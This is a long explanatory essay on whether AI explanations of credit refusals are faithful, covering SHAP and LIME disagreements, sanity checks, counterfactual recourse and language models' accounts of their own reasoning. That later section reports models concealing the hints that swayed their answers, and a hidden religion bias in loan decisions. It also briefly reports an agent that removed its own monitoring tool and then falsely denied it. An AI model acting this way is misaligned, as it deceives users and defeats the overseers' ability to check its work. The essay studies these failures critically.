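| Borderline group in the American notice (40, 10, 0) | 60 | −10 | +10 | −10 | Income and missed payments |
| Same income, clean record (30, 0, 0) | 70 | 0 | −10 | −10 | Debt and missed payments |

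Every row is correct, and the lender chooses which one the applicant sees. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference group, because that choice determines which question the explanation answers. If she wants to know why she did worse than most people, she needs a comparison with all applicants, but if she wants to know what separated her from the people who barely got in, she needs a comparison with the borderline group.

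An applicant who wants to reapply would learn more from a comparison with the borderline group, because the total of −10 equals her shortfall. Against all applicants, the total is −20, twice her shortfall. But a borderline group is small and its composition can change. Both borderline groups in the table average 60, yet her debt counts against her in one comparison and in her favour in the other.

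A lender free to choose the comparison group might cite "income", which few applicants would dispute, rather than "missed payments", which an applicant might be able to prove wrong. The lender would be telling the truth about its model while steering the applicant away from an error in her record. At a minimum, an honest letter would name the comparison group, and the lender would choose that group before seeing whose refusals it had to explain.

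### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

Some popular methods failed a much easier test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They reasoned that if an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what the model has learned should change the explanation.

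They destroyed it in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so a faithful map should no longer pick out the features that identify the object.

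GradCAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed as more of the network was randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A doctor who saw the outline of an organ in such a map could conclude that the network had examined the right thing.

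Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, its output still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the attributions had become meaningless. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing and notes that for some of the others, the numerical measures disagreed with the visual impression.

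Explanations can be similarly misleading for models trained on tabular data. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a new image model, and the model's maps changed a lot, as they should. But the test can only rule methods out, because a method could respond to every change in a model and still describe the model badly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

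A more demanding test removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If those pixels mattered, accuracy should drop sharply, as it did in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). A lender could do the same with the inputs that its explanations cite most often. Because the test trains a new model, it can show that the inputs carry useful information, but not that the original model used them for a particular applicant.

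### When methods disagree

Even methods that depend on the model can give different answers. For the credit formula, Gradient times Input gives the same impacts as Kim and Routledge's specific explanation: +30 for income, −10 for debt and −10 for missed payments. SHAP against all applicants gives −10 for income, −2 for debt and −8 for missed payments. Income therefore helps her according to Gradient times Input but hurts her according to SHAP. Both results are correct, because +30 is measured against no income and −10 against the average income.

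Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees said methods disagreed when they named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but did not expect the exact values to match.

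The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposed rankings (a negative rank correlation) for more than one person. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. Agreement was much better when LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

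In a second study, 25 participants, 12 of them from the interviews, saw pairs of explanations that the researchers had picked because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time when it was on offer, and Gradient times Input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it came out, and another third which explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 who said they met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, about a third had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness or something like it.

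Choosing an explanation by intuition means choosing the one that seems most plausible. If a lender's model had learned something foolish, the lender's analysts would tend to discard an explanation that revealed this and send applicants one that made sense.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that different methods would agree about them. That may spare analysts from having to choose between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of truth, since two methods can make the same error. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They trace the conflicts to choices built into each method that its users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the case with, and which variations count as nearby. They want researchers to report these choices with every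 attribution. Their view seems right for methods that accurately measure different things, but it should not excuse a method that is inaccurate about the thing it is meant to measure.

Disagreement between explanations can also come from the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, such as two tree-based ones, and less between models of different types. A lender that switched types might therefore give applicants different reasons for the same decisions. The paper also offers a score that predicts which cases have explanations that stay consistent across model types. A lender could use it to flag doubtful explanations.

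### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An applicant who reads that her income contributed −10 will probably infer that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can be worthless. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The contributions must add up to the difference between the output and the reference average, and when a model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's contribution must depend only on that input's effect.

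For example, suppose that everyone in the reference group earns 40, ignoring the other inputs. One model gives a score of 50 at an income of 30, rising steadily to 60 at 40. Another also gives 50 at 30, but the score dips to 48 at 32 before rising to 60 at 40. SHAP gives her income of 30 a value of −10 under both models, because it records only the difference between the scores at 30 and 40. Yet earning an extra thousand would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second.

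The theorem generalises this. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting some behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting that the model lacks it, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. For any rule that looks only at the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such rule can guarantee anything better than guessing. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include shapes like the one with the dip, and ordinary neural networks are. Nor does a contribution of zero show that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival, which is the inference the theorem undermines.

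The theorem covers the worst case, which might be rare in real models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. For each of 20 cases, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

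Despite the theorem, SHAP's account of how the applicant's score differs from the average is still true. It misleads only when someone reads it as a prediction of what would happen if her income changed. The theorem also doesn't apply to models known to be linear. Someone who knows that the credit formula is a weighted sum and that the reference income is 40 can divide the contribution of −10 by the −10 gap between the applicant's income and the reference, which gives the correct weight of +1. The applicant could do this only if the lender told her both facts.

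Despite the theorem, anyone can still test a model by changing the input and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such tests will reveal whether a model responds to an input, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. It is practical for an auditor to run a credit model that many times.

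*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two inputs rise and fall together, a ranking of inputs by importance cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender records both annual income and monthly salary payments. One model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on salary payments. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and salary payments first for the other, so the ranking is not stable across models. The only way to keep it both faithful and stable is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

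Despite this instability, the explanation can still be true of the particular stored model that refused an applicant. But if the lender retrains its model before she appeals, her reasons might change even though nothing about her has. The lender could avoid this by treating related inputs as one reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by showing that numbers for groups of inputs can represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs that separate numbers for each input cannot.

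### When the explainer has something to hide

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has other priorities. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable in adversarial situations.

Some argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, only several reasonable ways to summarise how the model behaves. A bank that uses such a model can therefore choose whichever combination of explanation method, settings, reference data and even exact model suits it, without telling an outright lie. Researchers have also shown that a deployer can produce reassuring explanations for a model that discriminates.

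Their experiments show how much choice the bank has among explanations. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a counterfactual-based method gave the most weight to capital gains. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every applicant. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), which examined about 92,000 explanations, likewise concluded that a malicious provider could include or leave out whichever features it wanted. Each of those counterfactuals may be true, so checking them against the model would not reveal that the provider had picked the ones that suited it.

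Bordt and colleagues think that having an outside examiner check the bank's explanations would make the explanations redundant. To check them, the examiner needs to be able to run the model, and she could then test it directly for discrimination, using data she has chosen.

This argument is persuasive when applied to auditors, but less so when applied to the refused applicant. She cannot run the model, and she would not learn from an auditor's tests whether her own file contains a mistake. Bordt and colleagues also do not claim that running the model would settle every legal question.

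An explanation can be false even when there is no single true reason. One that blames the applicant's address is wrong under any method, and once the method, settings and reference group are fixed, SHAP has one right answer. A regulator could remove much of the discretion by fixing them for all lenders. Lenders would still choose their own models, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could easily show that such a choice was improper. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of post-hoc methods in general. According to the paper, they can succeed, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this because it optimizes only for accurate predictions, and even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary if an equally good model would have had a different one.

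Switching to an interpretable model would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. The credit formula is very simple, but the lender could still choose among the four attributions in the table unless it showed the applicant the formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm's account did not seem to match its own assessment, and the problem was discovered because a court could demand more information than the firm had offered.

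### Checks before accepting a method

The lender cannot determine from a single score whether a method is faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares measures of faithfulness for tabular data and finds that users are still unclear how to proceed, despite having many measures to choose from. Several simple tests that a method can clearly fail are more useful than an average of such measures.

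One good test is to run the method on a case where the tester already knows the answer. The lender could add a fourth input that the three-input formula ignores, then apply the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) does something similar for language, comparing attribution methods on artificial strings of full stops and commas. If a method keeps scoring one symbol or position higher whatever the model has learned, the bias comes from the method.

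| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Write down the method, settings and reference group before explaining any refusals | Two analysts with the same records produce different main reasons |
| Add up the contributions (for SHAP) | They do not lead from the reference score to the applicant's score |
| Measure how well the simple model fits nearby cases (for LIME) | It often disagrees with the real model about them |
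| Explain a formula whose workings are known | The method blames an input that the formula ignores |
| Replace the model's weights with random numbers | The explanations hardly change |
| Retrain on shuffled repayment records | The explanations still give the usual sensible reasons |
| Change the input that the letter blames and run the stored model again | The score does not move, or moves the wrong way |
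| Repeat the explanation with new random variations | The main reason changes |
| Retrain on a fresh sample of past applicants | Two related inputs swap places |
| Compare with a second method | They conflict, and nobody can say what different questions they answer |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A method is unfit for explaining refusals if it attributes them to an input the model doesn't use, or if its explanations stay the same when the model changes, even if the letters it produces are clear. If related inputs swap places in the ranking, the lender can report them together. If a second method gives a conflicting ranking, someone should investigate, and the lender should not present either ranking as the reason for the refusal until the conflict is resolved.

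The check that reruns the stored model should have the largest sample, because it tests what applicants will do with the letter. The lender could test the claim in 300 past refusals drawn at random. If it finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one letter in a hundred is wrong in this way. A lender that sends 100,000 refusals a year could still be misleading nearly a thousand people, so it would need to use a larger sample or check every letter before sending it.

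## Explanations that language models give of themselves

An analyst has to set up and run LIME or SHAP, but a language model will give reasons for its own output in seconds to anyone who asks. A lender could let its scoring formula decide on an application and have a language model draft the letter explaining the decision, in which case the lender can check every sentence of the letter against the formula. If the language model instead reads the application and decides, the lender has no formula to check against and must find out by experiment whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

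### Three kinds of text

A chain of thought can influence a model's decision because it comes before the answer, whereas a reason given afterwards cannot. Users often see neither, only a summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the interfaces for Claude and for OpenAI's models return only a short summary of the reasoning, written by a separate model. If a lender files this summary as "the model's reasoning", its records contain the second model's paraphrase, not the original text.

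The visible answer also leaves out things in the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and collected 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B produced 819 such answers without a single hint word, although 93% of its chains of thought had one. Young counted keywords, so the count missed paraphrases. An applicant normally receives the answer, the less informative of the two texts.

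A model discloses more when asked directly, but not reliably. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which covers over 9,000 cases and 11 models, the models almost never mentioned a hint they had been given unless asked about it. When they were required to report hints, they also reported hints that did not exist. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely told the user it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

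### Why fluent text can misdescribe its source

Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network approximated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts handled the addition itself. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model had learned to add separately from learning how people describe addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

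The design of language models may be part of the reason their explanations don't always match how they reached an answer. A model runs many calculations in parallel, but a written explanation can follow only one sequence of them. The model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12.

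A language model can give a plausible reason for refusing credit, whatever caused its decision, because lenders' usual reasons, such as low income, high debt and missed payments, are common in its training text. The way the model is trained may also encourage such answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when people prompt an ordinary language model to reason aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

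### Tests with planted hints

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

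Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hint might be an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and calculated

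acknowledgement rate = cases where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A long, careful-looking explanation was therefore not necessarily complete. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which the hint for a trigonometry problem was "the answer is 4", and the model invented several lines of arithmetic that ended in 4.

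### Whether newer models do better

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, but this is poor evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous, and the company serving the model might have updated it. The scoring method matters a great deal, since the average for all 12 models was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another.

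Comparisons within Young's test are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, against 74.8% for the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. Both comparisons suggest improvement, though there are only two pairs of models. Training aimed at the problem may also help, since *CRoS* (2026) reports more faithful reasoning after adding a reward for it.

Hint tests become less useful as models stop falling for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and others, and collected a yes-or-no decision and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the decision on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

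(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, the explanations remove 30% of the errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20), so the score is 30%.

Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped, but most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the Claude 4.5 models' explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. The 2.2-point difference suggests some self-knowledge, but the remaining 28 points could come from any sensible account of the case.

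Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. The figure was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

These results don't show how far the leading closed models have improved, because Chen's and Mayne's teams measured different things and newer models have since appeared. A model that misled people much less often would still need checking.

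### Influences that nobody planted

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned influences on ordinary decisions, including decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model proposed factors that might matter and, for each factor, wrote pairs of applications that differed only in that factor. The researchers ran each pair through the model under test, found the pairs that received different decisions, and checked whether the chain of thought cited the factor as a reason.

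Adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's credit decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look like a normal credit assessment on its own.

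The method can miss factors that the proposing model doesn't generate, and an edit may change more than it should. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate factors because of such edits. They also don't determine whether each influence is improper, since an explanation can omit a legitimate factor too.

### When the reasoning text is informative

The case for chains of thought is strongest where the model needs them. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out, reasoning aloud makes models more capable and puts more of the relevant computation into words. If a model can't work out an applicant's average income from two years of irregular bank deposits without writing down running totals, those totals are part of how it reaches the decision, and an auditor can check them for mistakes. But a model could work out the credit formula's 40 + 30 − 10 − 10 without writing anything,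 so whatever it writes may play no part in its decision.

An auditor can test whether a model's chain of thought affects its decision by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the auditor changes an income of 30 to 45 and the decision stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that line. Barez and colleagues caution that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model normally writes, in which case the answer might change only because the text is unusual.

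Passing this test shows that the text contributed to the answer but, as Arcuschin and colleagues stress, not that the text is complete. A model could depend on its written arithmetic and still have an unstated influence, such as the applicant's religion, affect how it weighs the result.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends chains of thought against the hint tests by arguing that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short account omits something, and letting models write more raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a reasonable defence of the text as a tool for developers, but it doesn't help an American lender much, because the official commentary on credit notices, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026),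 forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal. If religion or writing style decided the case, a letter that cites only debt breaks that rule even if debt also counted.

Others hold that a plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasoning that a model supplies, even if the model actually reached the diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases. But the refused applicant has only the letter, and so cannot check the explanation as a doctor can by examining the patient.

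### Looking inside the model

Internal analysis offers evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Young cites Boppana and colleagues, who used small programs called probes to read a network's internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then go on producing reasoning. If a probe could read "refuse" before a lending model had reached the applicant's payment history, the model's later sentences about her missed payment would be suspect. Researchers can also alter the internal activity linked to a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes.

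For now, altering a model's internal activity to test its explanations can catch some false ones but can't certify true ones. Because a model may have several routes to an answer, blocking one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model had been using it. The changes can also have unintended side effects. A lender that rents a model through an online interface usually can't see the internals, but it can change the input and run the model again.

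### A test for the refusal letter

A lender should not send an applicant a chain of thought, or a summary of one, as the explanation of her refusal. It can give that text to an auditor as a source of leads. A letter written by a language model may go to her if it passes three checks against the system that made the decision:

- Every factor it cites was in the information that the system used.
- Changing that factor, and nothing else, moves the result in the direction the letter implies.
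- Following any advice exactly as written leads to approval.

The checks are simplest when the language model only drafts the letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that, in credit, language models are better suited to putting an auditable ranking of factors into words than to working out the ranking themselves. But a letter can match its ranking and still give untested advice. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values. The letter reproduced their sizes, signs and order perfectly, and it advised the applicant to ask for a shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months. The credit model had put his risk at 70%, and approval required 25% or less. SHAP values can't establish that a shorter loan would close that gap, so the lender would have to rerun the model with an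 18-month term to find out.

A model's explanation of a refusal can give a true reason but omit others that would lead to a second refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made by fixed rules, such as those for American public housing. One family was ineligible both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. A model's letter mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would be refused again. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, changing only the cited facts could not have reversed the refusal. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, avoided this failure in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons, but in an average of only 84% of cases with four or more independent reasons.

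A lender that owns the decision system can rerun the decision, which is a stronger safeguard than having another language model review the letter. Arunkumar's three reviewer models gave high marks for correctness to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and the marks depended little on whether the explanations would help. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, two of the models judged well and the third much less well.

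Suppose a language model drafts the applicant's letter from her file, and the lender tests each sentence against the stored formula, which gave her a score of 50 when she needed 60.

| Sentence in the draft | Test | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a missed payment on record." | With no missed payment, she scores 60 | Keeps it and tells her how to dispute the record |
| "You changed jobs recently." | The formula has no input for this | Deletes it |
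| "Your debt counted against you." | With no debt, she scores 60 | Keeps it |
| "Reducing your debt to 3 would be enough." | 40 + 30 − 6 − 10 = 54 | Changes it to say that she would have to clear the debt |

If the language model made the decision itself, one rerun is not enough, because the same application can get different answers. Suppose the model refuses her original application in 180 of 200 runs. If it refuses in only 90 of 200 after the lender removes the missed payment everywhere it appears in the file, the missed payment clearly mattered. If it still refuses in 176, chance could explain the difference, and the lender must delete the reason, however sensible it sounds.

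The lender also has to vary things the letter does not mention, such as the applicant's name, religion and writing style. At these refusal rates, 200 runs of each version give a margin of error of about six points, so an effect of 3.7 points could easily go unnoticed in one application. The lender therefore needs a separate test across many applications. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an audit that starts with close calls, which the model approves between 25% and 75% of the time, and changes one part at a time. Close calls are useful for this test because a small influence can change the decision.

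The letter needs a label that states what wrote it, what made the decision, and how the lender checked the reasons. The label might read: "A language model drafted this letter. Our scoring formula made the decision. We checked each reason by changing that factor and running the formula again." The lender should add the name of someone who can correct the decision. If the language model made the decision, the lender has to say so on the label and should describe the reasons as factors that changed the result in tests, not as a record of the model's thinking.

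Sometimes no reason will pass the test. Asking the model for a better-worded letter would then only hide that the lender does not know why it refused the applicant. The lender should withdraw the refusal and decide the application again, using a loan officer or a scorecard.

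## Autonomy: explanations people can act on

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still give a rejected loan applicant nothing she can act on. Counterfactual explanations seem more useful because each one names a change that would have led to approval, but they help only if she can make the change and the lender then approves her.

### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues reverse the way engineers train a model. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and instead adjusts the applicant's inputs until the output reaches the one she wants. It looks for the altered inputs x′ that solve

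minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x stands for her real inputs, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The squared term is a penalty for missing the target, and d is a penalty for changing a lot. The software keeps raising λ, the weight on the target, until the result is close enough to y′.

The answer depends heavily on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

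d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where the sum covers every input k. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the distance from the median within which half of the people in the data fall. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up plain differences also tends to leave most inputs alone, which keeps the explanation short.

Squared differences work less well. For the credit formula, the smallest change by that measure is to an income of 30.1, a debt of 4.8 and 0.05 missed payments. This scores 60, but nobody can miss 0.05 of a payment. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with data on law students that recorded race as 0 or 1, where their first results gave students fractional or negative races. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for Black students included being white. No student can act on that, but it is good evidence for a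 complaint. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not prove that the model ignores race.

Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 10 is then a distance of 10 ÷ 10 = 1, and clearing her debt is a distance of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so the software recommends raising her income. Another lender might use the same formula but have customers with more similar incomes, giving a MAD for income of 5. The income change would then be a distance of 2, and that lender's software would recommend clearing the debt. The formula doesn't work for missed payments, because most applicants have none. The MAD is therefore zero, and someone has to choose another number to divide by.

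Barocas and colleagues object that distances like these reflect the lender's data and ignore how much money, effort or time a change would take the applicant, which varies from person to person. Wachter and colleagues partly agree. They call their measure a sensible first choice that analysts should refine for each task, and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

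### When understanding and action conflict

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals could help a person understand a decision, contest it and change the result. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that one counterfactual may not do all three. They imagine a bank that rejects a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully say that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved the same person with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The first explanation gives the main reason and may support a legal challenge, but applicants can't change their age. The second gives the applicant something to do but hides the main reason.

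Whether the applicant can act on an explanation that cites her missed payment similarly depends on whether the record is correct. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, "we would have approved you without the missed payment" is the most useful thing it could tell her, because she can have the record corrected. If she did miss the payment, the same explanation helps her understand the refusal but gives her nothing she can do about it.

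Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding before recourse. *From Explanation to Recommendation* separates the two completely, treating recourse as a problem of recommendation, not explanation. It proposes judging recommendations by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be. The separation seems right for the letter, because the applicant is less likely to mistake "raise your income to 40" for the reason she was refused if the lender labels it as advice.

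### What people can change

The search by itself has no way of knowing that people can't get younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict it to changes a person could make. Their program solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a in A(x)

where a is the action, meaning the change to each input, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with inputs x. An analyst can specify that age is fixed, that education can only rise and that nobody can hold half a credit card. For a linear model, such as the credit formula, the program either returns the cheapest action or proves that none exists. The proof is valuable because an ordinary search that finds nothing may simply have missed something.

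Ustun and colleagues tested this on records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of a model, changing only a setting that controls how many inputs it uses. The setting had little effect on accuracy, but some versions left people with no way to get approved. The cause was an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover. The credit formula has the same defect, since it counts a missed payment no matter how old it is. If it counted only missed payments from the past two years, the applicant could get her ten points back by waiting.

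Recourse can also exist but be too difficult to achieve. Someone with no debt but five missed payments would need an income of 70 to pass. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a model might require someone to raise their income from $50,000 a year to $1 million, and they recommend auditing how difficult recourse is as well as whether it exists. The difficulty can also differ between groups, which is a question of fairness.

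Lists of reasons work badly as advice. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public lending datasets and explained each refusal with up to four reasons. On data from FICO, a simple linear model refused 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have got approval by changing one input and 36.8% only by changing two or more; 22.2% could not have got it at all. Yet 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no input that could have led to approval if changed alone. Removing inputs that nobody can change lowered the SHAP figure only to 70.3%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because some of the lists might still help a person who changed several inputs at once.

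Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness, which is the share of possible changes to an input that would lead to approval. Suppose the applicant's income could rise to any whole number from 31 to 50. Eleven of those twenty values are 40 or more, which is enough for approval, so income scores 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. Her debt could fall to 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0, and only 0 would lead to approval, so debt scores 0.2. A missed payment that really happened scores 0. But the ranking depends on the ranges. If the highest income she could reach is 40, only one of the ten possible values would lead to approval, so income scores 0.1, below debt.

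Even a responsive input can mislead people if the letter doesn't say how far to move it, or in which direction. In one of their models, a person using 99% of her available credit would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. The credit formula has no such reversals, because more income and less debt always help. These cases are a strong practical argument for requiring that consistency of any model whose outputs people will use as advice.

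Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people whom no change would help, and alerting developers or regulators. The alert is a good idea, but a person who cannot change the result may still want to know how the lender treated her, and American law entitles her to the reasons. The lender should give her those reasons and tell her plainly that it knows of no change that would be enough.

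### Why recourse matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) make the main moral argument for recourse in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. They cite a study from New Jersey, where 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

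They say a person has recourse when she could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of circumstances and knows that she could. This draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, one that delivers a benefit across many possible situations and not only in the actual one. Friendship is an example, because a friend would help you if things went wrong, even if nothing does. A person with recourse can plan years ahead without fearing that one refusal will ruin everything. They also offer a Kantian argument that if human dignity rests on choosing goals and directing one's own life, then respecting it requires making the rules people live under understandable.

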